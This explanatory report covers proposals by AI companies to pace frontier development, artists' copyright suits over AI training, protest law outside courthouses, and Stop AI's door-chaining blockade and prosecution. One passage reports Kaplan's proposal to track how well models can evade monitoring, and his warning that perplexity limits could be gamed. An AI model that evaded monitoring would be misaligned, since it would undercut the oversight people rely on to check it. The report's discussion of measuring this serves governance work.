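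By the end of 2026, the largest American AI companies were discussing how they might slow down together, though none had proposed a permanent ban. Anthropic's research institute said it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Sloan quotes this statement and thinks it reflects the spirit of Stop the AI Race's demand. But Anthropic added that systems for verifying a pause would have to exist first.

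Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objected that the companies should not be deciding this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and asked whether the industry should regulate itself. Leading companies can benefit from rules that keep everyone in their current positions. Stop AI avoids that conflict of interest by addressing governments and proposing an agency that excludes anyone who benefits from AI.

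On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They presented human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is nearly the reverse of Stop AI's position, since the proposal is to approach superintelligence in stages. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that did not.

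They did suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores the week before and suggested that companies use them, along with other measurements, to set common limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

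Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks such as writing code and gets feedback on the results. Perplexity reflects only pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but less capable overall, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

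Kaplan also warned that a company could easily get around the limit by making its model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that does not do what people intend. He proposed tracking perplexity alongside how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

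In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. He found that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models follow the same pattern, which he says is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

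## Why did the protesters object to AI's use of artists' work?

The organisers of the noon protests objected to AI's use of artists' work as well as to the AI race, but only their announcement mentions this complaint. No account from the courthouse includes a speech, sign or interview about artists, so it is unclear whether the protesters wanted payment for artists, a right for them to refuse or an end to AI-generated art. The court could not rule on the complaint because Musk's claims did not involve copyright, though the trial could still draw attention to it.

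Stop AI had written about the subject before, though it may not have written the announcement. In its proposal, the group says that generative AI, which produces text, pictures, sound or video, "blatantly steals" from writers, actors and artists. It cites the novelist George R.R. Martin's copyright suit against OpenAI and a legal threat from the actor Scarlett Johansson. Johansson's complaint was different, because she objected to a ChatGPT voice that sounded like hers, and OpenAI said it had hired another actress. Stop AI asks governments to ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and to destroy any that already exist.

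### How a model learns from pictures and then competes with their makers

The developer of an image generator first collects a huge number of captioned pictures from the web. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, learned from roughly two billion. During training, a computer adds random noise to a picture, and the model uses the caption to help predict that noise. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to improve its next prediction. Eventually the model can start with pure noise and a new caption, and remove noise until it has made a new picture. Language models learn from books, and music generators learn from recordings.

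The developer has to copy each work to train a model on it, usually without asking. The finished model can't hold copies of most of the pictures, but it does hold a few. Stable Diffusion's first public version was a file of about 4 gigabytes, or two bytes per picture, which is less than it takes to store the word "cat". *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports a test using the captions of 350,000 pictures that appeared especially often in the training data, which produced near-copies of 109. Stop AI says that generative AI produces work "identical, or nearly identical, to the original". This does happen, but not usually. Models are more likely to reproduce famous film characters, because the training data contains so many pictures of each one.

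Most illustrators have more to fear from new pictures in their style than from copies of their work. Copyright protects a particular picture but not a style, so anyone may imitate an illustrator's style, and an image generator can do it in seconds for almost nothing. Photographers face similar competition, because a customer who needs a picture of a car may not care whether it was photographed or generated. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

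Bay City News used ChatGPT images to illustrate its reports on the Musk trial, which The Mendocino Voice republished, while KQED's *Inside Elon Musk and Sam Altman's Battle Over OpenAI* used a drawing by the courtroom artist Vicki Behringer. The ChatGPT images were jokey cartoons, and without AI the news service might have paid a cartoonist or run no cartoon. An artist lost work only if the news service would otherwise have paid one, which is one reason the harm is hard to measure.

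### Consent, credit and payment

The Associated Press (2024) reported that musicians from ABBA, Radiohead and The Cure joined thousands of other artists in an October 2024 letter that called unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to their livelihoods. A licence gives permission on terms that often include payment, but artists can want one without the other.

Consent means that artists can refuse to let developers use their work. Under an opt-out system, a developer may use a picture until its maker objects, which puts the burden on the artist, who may not know that anyone has copied it. An opt-in system requires the developer to ask first. The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, an Australian union, asked a Senate committee in July 2024 for an opt-out, the weaker of the two. It also wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training material and compensate the people who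 made it, according to Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026).

The argument for paying artists is that developers already pay for everything else they need. Ed Newton-Rex runs Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI companies whose training practices respect creators' rights. In Tech.co's *Radiohead, ABBA, Kevin Bacon and More Fight Back Against AI*, he says developers spend as much as a million dollars on an engineer and a billion on a model, but expect to take the training data for free. The artists' complaint is largely about scale. A developer could reply that human artists also learn from other people's pictures without paying, but no human artist studies two billion pictures and then takes orders from millions of customers at once.

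Credit is harder to provide because a generated picture usually draws a little on a great many works and has no single source to name. A 3D artist in Los Angeles sued Meta on the narrower claim that it had removed copyright information from art used in training. A judge dismissed the suit but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

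If a law set a standard fee for using artists' work, some artists could be paid for uses they would have preferred to refuse. An opt-out would let artists refuse but wouldn't pay anyone. Neither would satisfy an artist who objects to AI art in principle.

### Fair use, applied to one illustrator

Fair use is a US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider four factors together. Suppose an illustrator has put 500 pictures from children's books on her website, and a company copies them all, along with two billion others, to train an image generator.

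| Factor | The illustrator's argument | The developer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | The company copied pictures in order to sell a product that makes pictures | Training finds patterns for making new pictures, which is a different purpose from displaying hers |
| Nature of the work | Her pictures are creative, and copyright protects creative work most strongly | She had already published them |
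| Amount used | The company took every picture whole | Training needs whole pictures, and users hardly ever see one of hers |
| Effect on the market | Publishers can generate pictures instead of hiring her, and she lost a licence fee | The new pictures don't replace any particular picture of hers, and anyone may compete in her style |

The first and fourth factors usually matter most. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. The Supreme Court made this harder to show in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol had changed the style, but his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine for an article about Prince, and Goldsmith could have sold her photograph for much the same use. The illustrator could argue that a generated picture in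 a children's book likewise serves the same purpose as one of hers. The developer would answer that the copying took place during training, which is a different activity from illustrating a book.

The fourth factor raises the problem of market dilution, in which large numbers of new AI works harm the makers of existing works even if the new works copy none of them. Suppose the generator takes 30 of every 100 commissions that illustrators used to get. The illustrator loses income, but she would have lost about as much if the company had left out her 500 pictures, since they were only 0.000025% of the training data. By this reasoning, the company's use of her particular work did her almost no harm. The company could make the same argument to every illustrator, even though it could not have built the generator without their combined work.

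### The developers' case

OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works rather than reproduce them. Law professor Sag (2026) makes this argument in detail in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The brief formally supports neither side, but Sag contends that training was "profoundly transformative". He argues that courts should judge a model by what it produces under realistic conditions and give less weight to an occasional near-copy obtained by a determined researcher. He also argues that when a use is this transformative, it is essentially irrelevant that it is commercial.

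Sag calls market dilution speculative. He says copyright gives rights to individuals and is badly suited to a harm that falls on a whole profession, as in the illustrator's case. But he accepts that AI works might sometimes substitute indirectly for a writer's or artist's work in a way the law should recognise. He also thinks that failing to get lawful access to a work could count against a developer.

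Sag also says nobody could license content at the scale of the internet. For Stable Diffusion, a fee of one dollar per picture would come to about $2 billion, plus the cost of finding the owners, but the illustrator with 500 pictures would get only $500. A fee large enough to replace her lost commissions would be far more than most developers could afford.

Licensing may still be possible where a few companies own many works. Major record labels now supply their catalogues to AI music companies for training and remixing, according to *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future*. A label can license a vast number of songs in one contract. Illustrators mostly work alone, so they would probably need something like the societies that collect royalties for songwriters.

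Creators don't all agree. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guilds among those who filed briefs against OpenAI and Microsoft. But Authors Alliance, which also represents writers, backed the companies, as did the American Library Association. Libraries and scholars also rely on fair use, and a ruling that narrowed it for AI companies could narrow it for them too.

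### What the courts have decided

Two judges in the federal trial court that later heard Musk's case ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train Anthropic's Claude models. Judge William Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use, even if the company later trained on some of them lawfully.

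Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge has given final approval and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers. The settlement covers about 482,000 books, which comes to roughly $3,100 per book, or $2,900 after those fees. Many authors must share that with a publisher, and an equal split would leave them about $1,450. The settlement compensates authors for piracy and does not set a price for training. Anthropic could have bought and scanned the same books for much less, and under Alsup's ruling it would have owed the authors nothing more.

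Some authors opted out of the settlement and sued Anthropic separately. The company says they sued too late under a three-year statute of limitations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but his reasoning was much less favourable to developers than Alsup's. He thought market dilution could defeat a fair use defence in many cases, and criticised Alsup for comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write, because children who learn to write don't produce millions of books. The authors lost because they had presented almost no evidence that Llama was harming sales of their books. Chhabria stressed that he was ruling only that these authors had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful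 in general.

The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a May 2025 report on generative AI training. It concluded that only some training would be fair use, and it accepted that market dilution could count as harm. It said developers would have a weak fair use claim if they made commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing ones, especially if they had obtained the originals illegally. It recommended letting a licensing market develop before the government intervened. Courts may consider the report but need not follow it. The Justice Department has since told a court that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

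On 29 September 2026, a US appeals court ruled against the developer in a case about fair use in AI training. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appeals court to rule on the question. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS Intelligence trained a rival search engine on about 25,000 memos, many with questions taken from headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to their owner's and wanted to compete directly with it. ROSS had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

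Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the rights holders' reading of the decision, but Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the decision does a disservice to fair use. The ruling doesn't bind courts in New York or California, where most of the large AI cases are. It is also hard to apply to those cases, because ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new. A developer can argue that a generator transforms its material much more than ROSS did, while an illustrator can argue that the generator competes with her just as directly as ROSS competed with Thomson Reuters.

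### The cases still to come

In Manhattan, Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The publishers say 10.8 million of their works are at issue (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). News publishers also object to chatbots retrieving their articles while answering questions (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

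The judge in a separate suit against Anthropic over song lyrics called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

No US court appears to have decided whether training an image generator is fair use. Illustrators brought the first class action against image-generation companies in January 2023, suing Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and later added Runway. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the hearing that could settle much of the case has been moved to 29 September 2027. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are also suing Midjourney, and in August 2026 they were still opposing its attempt to narrow their claims, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. An illustrator whose main asset is her style has a weaker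 claim than the film studios, which can point to their own characters in the generated pictures.

### Does this complaint belong with the demand to end the race?

A company could satisfy many artists without slowing its AI development. The Stealing Isn't Innovation campaign, for example, wants licensing agreements, enforcement and a right to opt out, and OpenAI could grant all of that and still try to build AGI. Conversely, governments could ban superintelligence and leave today's image generators in use. A conditional pause on new frontier models would also not help an illustrator who is already losing work to existing ones.

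Stop AI's programme avoids this gap by banning both. It would also let the members of any profession vote to keep AI tools out of their work, though this would matter little to illustrators because AI-generated pictures would already be illegal. But the two bans need different justifications. An image generator is very unlikely to cause human extinction, so Stop AI's main argument doesn't justify banning one. If the objection is that developers took artists' work without permission, a generator trained only on licensed pictures should be acceptable. Stop AI would ban that too, mainly because of fake videos, scams and sexual images made without consent. Many artists, including those who use AI in their own work, would think this goes too far.

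Competitive pressure is the better link between the demands. Asking permission takes time, and a company that waits for licences may fall behind one that copies without them. Alsup's ruling in the Anthropic case contains some evidence of this. It records that the company could have bought the books but chose pirated copies to avoid what its chief executive, Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". Competition doesn't excuse that, but it helps to explain why companies copy so freely. A rule requiring every developer to get licences would remove the advantage of copying, much as an agreement to halt together would remove the advantage of racing.

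Both artists and the activists who worry about superintelligence can gain from an alliance. The activists are asking people to act on a forecast, so it helps them to have allies who can describe something that has already happened to them. Artists also bring unions and famous supporters. In return, they get allies who will protest outside a courthouse and an argument that their problem is part of a larger one.

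But the alliance makes victory harder to define. A payment of $3,100 per book is a victory for an author who wanted compensation but does nothing for someone who wants Anthropic to stop. Licensing could divide the allies, because an artist who earns royalties from an AI company has a reason to want it to grow. Licensing might also help the leading companies, which can afford to pay for data when smaller rivals can't.

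## What does the law allow outside a courthouse, and how did Stop AI's blockades differ?

The protesters in Oakland had a right to criticize the AI race, the treatment of artists, Musk or Altman from the public sidewalk, as long as they were not trying to influence the trial. Fourteen months earlier, Stop AI members had illegally chained OpenAI's doors shut in San Francisco, and one of them later went to jail for it.

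### Pavements, plazas and permits

The First Amendment gives speech its strongest protection in streets, parks and pavements, which courts call traditional public forums. In *United States v. Grace* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the pavement around its own building. A federal law banned signs promoting a cause on the Court's grounds, which it defined to include the surrounding pavements. Police had threatened to arrest Mary Grace for standing on the pavement with a sign showing the text of the First Amendment. The Court ruled that the ban could not apply to the pavements, because nothing distinguished them from any others in Washington.

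Governments may still regulate when, where and how people protest on a pavement, but the rules must not depend on the protesters' message. They must also be narrowly tailored to a significant interest, such as keeping an entrance clear, and leave people other good ways to communicate. An officer in Oakland could therefore have told protesters to leave a path to the courthouse door, but could not have removed signs against AI while leaving signs in favour of it.

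Protesters have weaker rights on the government's own land. In *Hodge v. Talkin* (2015), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban on signs in the Supreme Court's plaza, which it treated as part of the building rather than the street. The General Services Administration, which manages many federal courthouses and office buildings, requires a permit for events in their public areas, including lobbies and courtyards. Under its rules, officials must refuse a permit if the event would block access or disrupt government business, or if it is intended to influence a pending court case.

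A small group on a city pavement would not normally need a permit. In *Berger v. City of Seattle* (2009), the Ninth Circuit noted that it and almost every other federal appeals court to consider the question had refused to uphold permit requirements for individuals and small groups in public forums. The 25 or so protesters on the first day of the trial would probably have counted as a small group. A rally that spilled into the road could have needed a permit.

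It is unclear whether the protesters stayed on the city's pavement, whether any group had a permit, or whether the judge or the police gave them instructions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes the protesters as peaceful, which makes arrests unlikely. It also describes daily gatherings, which is more often than the other accounts show.

### Signs and the ban on influencing a trial

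Section 1507 of the federal criminal code restricts protest near a federal court, even on a public pavement. It makes it a crime to picket or parade in or near a federal court building with the intent of obstructing justice or of "influencing any judge, juror, witness, or court officer", according to the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Picketing or parading* (2011). The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison or both, according to Justia's *Picketing or parading* (2020). Congress passed the law in 1950, after sympathisers had picketed federal courthouses during the trials of Communist Party leaders.

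The Supreme Court considered a nearly identical Louisiana law in *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965). The Reverend B. Elton Cox had led about 2,000 students to the courthouse in Baton Rouge to protest the arrest of 23 others, who had picketed shops with segregated lunch counters. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that a state may protect trials from the pressure of crowds and prevent the public from suspecting that a crowd had swayed the judge. But it threw out Cox's conviction because the police chief had told the demonstrators they could stand across the street, and the state could not then punish them for standing too near. If an officer in Oakland had shown the protesters where to stand, they could have made the same argument.

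Under section 1507, whether picketing near judges is a crime depends on what the protesters intend. Above the Law, a legal news site, mocks "armchair lawyers" who quote the section without the words about intent, which makes it look like a ban on all such picketing. A sign that attacks AI in general is therefore the safest kind. Law360 recorded the slogan "No AI Over People", a goal that no verdict in Musk's case could have achieved.

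A sign that attacks a party carries more risk, though usually not much. "Musk v Altman: Everyone sucks here" insulted both sides, so a prosecutor would have struggled to say which verdict its owner wanted. "Elon Sucks", on the inflatable tube man, is a harder case. Musk, the plaintiff, also testified for three days that week. If the people who brought the tube man hoped to unnerve him or make jurors distrust him, they broke the law. But many people disliked Musk for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, and a prosecutor would have to prove the unlawful purpose beyond a reasonable doubt. A hypothetical sign reading "Jurors, don't let Altman steal a charity" would make that proof easy, because its wording shows that its owner wanted to sway jurors towards a particular verdict.

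The organisers' stated wish to reach the press also helps them, because people can choose a spot for its reporters without intending to influence the jury. A prosecutor could reply that a protester can have both aims, but would need evidence of intent to influence the jury.

Jurors may well have seen the protests. Miller (2026) reported in *Nine jurors selected to determine liability in US Musk, OpenAI trial* that protesters gathered outside during jury selection. Three of the nine jurors were nurses, and nurses were among those who warned about AI in hospitals at the mid-May rally. This overlap would matter under section 1507 only if the speakers had those jurors in mind, and nothing suggests that they did.

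A more serious risk was that jurors would hear outside what the judge had kept out of the courtroom. On 30 April, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the AI researcher Stuart Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" when he testified, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). A juror who passed a sign about human extinction on the way in would have seen the same idea without any cross-examination. But section 1507 requires intent, so a protester who was not thinking of the jury would have committed no crime, even if the sign influenced a juror. The judge could have told jurors to ignore the signs or had them use another entrance, and section 1507 does not limit her power to punish contempt.

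Handing out leaflets is riskier than holding a sign, because another federal law forbids trying to influence a juror in writing. But in 2012 Kimba Wood, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed a charge against Julian Heicklen, a retired chemistry professor who had handed out pamphlets outside a courthouse urging jurors to vote their consciences. She held that the law covered only attempts to influence a particular case. By that reasoning, a general leaflet about superintelligence would have been lawful in Oakland, but not one that told jurors to believe Musk.

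The Stop AI members who spoke to reporters on 18 May seem to have done so after the verdict, judging by their subject and Cull's caption. If so, they ran almost no legal risk, because the jury had finished and the judge had accepted its finding.

### The blockade of 22 February 2025

Stop AI's protests at OpenAI were meant to break the law. According to a Stop AI event notice, Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road outside one OpenAI office on 12 September 2024 and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. The group wrote that the two men would go on trial in January 2025 and argue that their actions were justified "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone".

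While those charges were pending, the group went to OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street in San Francisco. KQED, the local public broadcaster, had a reporter there. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would lock the doors, and invited bystanders to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter said they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He then locked a steel chain through the front door's handles, and several members of the group sat down in front.

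The two men were making different claims. People who commit civil disobedience usually admit they are breaking the law and accept the punishment to make a point, while someone who pleads necessity argues that the law excuses the act. Kaufmyn later did both, arguing necessity in court and saying she was willing to accept the consequences if she lost.

The offices were closed that Saturday, but OpenAI called the police. The officers told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026). Kaufmyn and others refused. Police issued citations, which order people to appear in court, and someone cut the chain off the door.

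On the pavement, the protesters would have had much the same protection as the people who later stood outside the courthouse in Oakland. The police offer would have let them keep their message, their audience and nearly the same position. They would have lost only the ability to block the door, which was the purpose of the blockade. The First Amendment did not protect blocking the door, because the government may forbid people to lock a building they do not own, whatever their reason.

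### The case against Wynd Kaufmyn

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours.

| Offence | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | Obstructing a business's staff or customers and refusing to leave when asked | Guilty, but the judge dismissed the charge |
| Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business | Entering land in order to obstruct the lawful business there | Guilty |
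| Unlawful assembly | Meeting with at least one other person to do something unlawful | Guilty |
| Refusing to disperse | Staying at a riot or an unlawful assembly after an order to leave | Guilty |

Neither the prosecutors nor KQED described any rioting, although the District Attorney's statement calls the last offence refusal to disperse "at a riot". The law also covers refusing to leave an unlawful assembly where there is no riot.

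KQED reported that Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner readily admitted obstructing OpenAI's business and wanted a trial to publicise their cause. Stop AI predicted that the trial would be the first in which a jury of ordinary people had to consider whether AI might cause human extinction.

In November 2025, a member of the defence team served Altman with a subpoena, an order to appear as a witness, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw it out. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial, and a judge quashed the subpoena in December. Gazetteer SF reported that Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it. She had cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI development would be "lights out for all of us".

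The subpoena brought the defendants national publicity, but it would have been of limited use in court. Although Altman might have confirmed that he once thought AI could be catastrophic, he could not have helped Kaufmyn show that she had to chain the door.

The court moved the trial from 21 November to 5 December, and then to 29 January. Kaufmyn went on trial alone in June 2026, and the San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced the conviction on 9 June. Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", said Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, who did not elaborate in Gazetteer SF's account. The judge may have dismissed it because the law on interfering with a business exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity, while the trespassing law has no such wording.

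The dismissal left three convictions. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because California gives prisoners credit for good behaviour. She could have faced a year in jail, and had guessed she would get 30 days. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. Begert also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which barred her from protesting on the pavement that the police had offered her. Mishaan said she would challenge that order.

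Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Endangering public safety is a strong description of a locked door at a closed office. It would be fairer if people were inside and needed that door to escape a fire, but she did not say in her statement that anyone was inside.

Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", and that she was not the one who should be in jail. She was 69 when she began her sentence on Friday 14 August. In a phone interview from jail for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she said AI might eventually kill everyone, but said more about its present uses in war and surveillance and its effects on jobs.

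She is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026). This is true only if "jailed" means serving a sentence after a conviction, because Reichstadter had already been held in jail. Police arrested him outside OpenAI on 4 December 2025 for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away, and KQED reported that he was still in the county jail without bond the next day.

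Reichstadter was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial was due to begin, since he spoke at her press conference. Evangelista issued an arrest warrant for Kirchner when he missed the hearing on 21 November. The outcome of both men's charges is unclear, as is whether Kaufmyn has appealed against her conviction.

### Could the danger of extinction excuse the blockade?

Necessity is a defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard is the usual example. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard instruction for jurors in the state, requires a defendant to prove all of the following:

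1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would also have believed this in the circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

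The defendant has to show only that each point is more likely true than not, which is easier than proving it beyond a reasonable doubt, but failing on any point is enough to lose.

Kaufmyn had little trouble meeting the third and sixth. The blockade was brief and took place on a day when the offices were closed, and any danger from it was tiny compared with human extinction. She had not built the technology she feared.

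The emergency was more doubtful. In November 2025, Kaufmyn said she and her co-defendants believed there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. Alexi's *What is the test for the defense of necessity?* quotes an appeals court's version of the test, which requires a "significant and imminent evil". A forecast about the next three years does not describe something as imminent as a blizzard. Kaufmyn could point to Justia's *CALCRIM No. 3402. Duress or Threats*, which says that a threat of future harm may support a necessity defence even when it is too distant for duress, the defence for people who commit a crime because someone threatened them. She could also repeat Stop AI's argument that there may be no second chance. That is a good reason for society to act early, but it is less clear that it creates an emergency for one person at one door on a particular Saturday.

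Her weakest point was the second. The police had offered her a legal alternative a few feet away. She could also lobby legislators, as she said she would do after her conviction, or protest at a courthouse full of reporters, as Stop AI did in Oakland. She could answer that lawful campaigning had not stopped the companies and that there was too little time to keep trying it. Courts rarely accept this, since almost anyone who has lost a political argument could say the same, and an alternative doesn't have to be certain to succeed to be adequate.

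The fourth and fifth points require more than a sincere and reasonable fear of AI. Kaufmyn had to believe that *the blockade* was necessary to prevent extinction, and a reasonable person would have had to agree. Blocking a door that was already closed for the weekend could hardly have delayed a dangerous AI system. Reichstadter described a different benefit when he told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world". Publicity might eventually lead to a law that could prevent a disaster, but that depends on what voters, legislators and foreign governments do, whereas the hiker gets out of the snow as soon as he breaks the window.

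For this reason, better evidence about the danger would not have made the defence succeed. KQED says members of Stop AI often cite Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A jury that accepted that figure, or a higher one, would still have to ask how much the chain had lowered the risk, and whether a lawful protest would have lowered it just as much.

Courts also weigh the harm the defendant tried to prevent against the harm the broken law is meant to prevent. Alexi's *What is the legal test for the necessity defense?* quotes an appeals court that calls the defence a "public policy decision" not to punish someone despite proof of the crime. If only the balance of harms mattered, Kaufmyn would win easily, because extinction is far worse than trespassing. The other requirements keep the defence from excusing nearly any crime committed in the name of preventing a large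 enough danger.

Lexplug's *People v. Miceli* summarises a California appeal in which the court held that a trial judge may refuse to instruct the jury on the necessity defence when the evidence does not support every element. The available evidence conflicts on whether Begert gave that instruction in Kaufmyn's case.

Russell testified for Kaufmyn, which suggests that the jury heard something about AI's dangers. Gonzalez Rogers had limited Russell's testimony in Oakland, where the dispute was about promises and money. In Kaufmyn's trial, the danger was relevant if the judge was considering a necessity defense. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the jurors were not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law, which implies that they considered the question. But ynet relied on American and British reports and may have inferred this from the verdict.

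The length of the trial, however, suggests that Begert did not allow the defence. Kaufmyn had predicted about ten days if the judge allowed it and fewer if he did not. If the trial began on 1 June as planned, no more than seven working days passed before Jenkins announced the conviction. This is weak evidence, because Kaufmyn was guessing and a judge can let an expert testify and then decide that the evidence falls short. If Begert refused the instruction, the verdict shows only that Kaufmyn did what she had admitted doing, not whether the jurors thought the danger of extinction could excuse it.

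The defence would have been even weaker if Stop AI had chained the federal courthouse in Oakland, because federal law would then have applied. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* says a federal judge must keep the defence from the jury unless the defendant's evidence, read as favourably as possible, would establish every element. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the same court ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not itself the target of the protest. The defendants had obstructed a tax office in Tucson to protest against American policy in El Salvador. Chaining a courthouse to protest against AI would closely fit the definition of indirect civil disobedience.

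### Kirchner's disappearance and the attack on Altman's home

Stop AI describes its blockades as nonviolent, and none of the charges against Kaufmyn required proof of violence. But in late 2025, the group came to fear that Kirchner, one of its founders, might hurt someone. One of the group's leaders said Kirchner punched him during a disagreement about the organisation. The group expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared within days.

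Stop AI members warned OpenAI and the police about Kirchner. On 21 November, the day he missed his court hearing, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of threats that the authorities believed came from him. Stop AI said publicly the next day that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of companies pursuing superintelligence, but that it still cared about him. Kirchner had posted that he was no longer associated with the group. No attack on the offices followed, and he was still missing in July 2026. When a reporter asked about him before her trial, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and urged him to get in touch.

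The episode is evidence that not everyone in Stop AI could be relied on to remain peaceful. Stop AI also reported a founder to the police and to the company it most wanted to close, even though silence would have spared the group embarrassment.

Stop AI condemned the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, and there is no evidence that the group planned it, encouraged it or knew about it beforehand. The suspect had earlier asked a question on the group's forum and, by the group's account, learned of its rule against violence.

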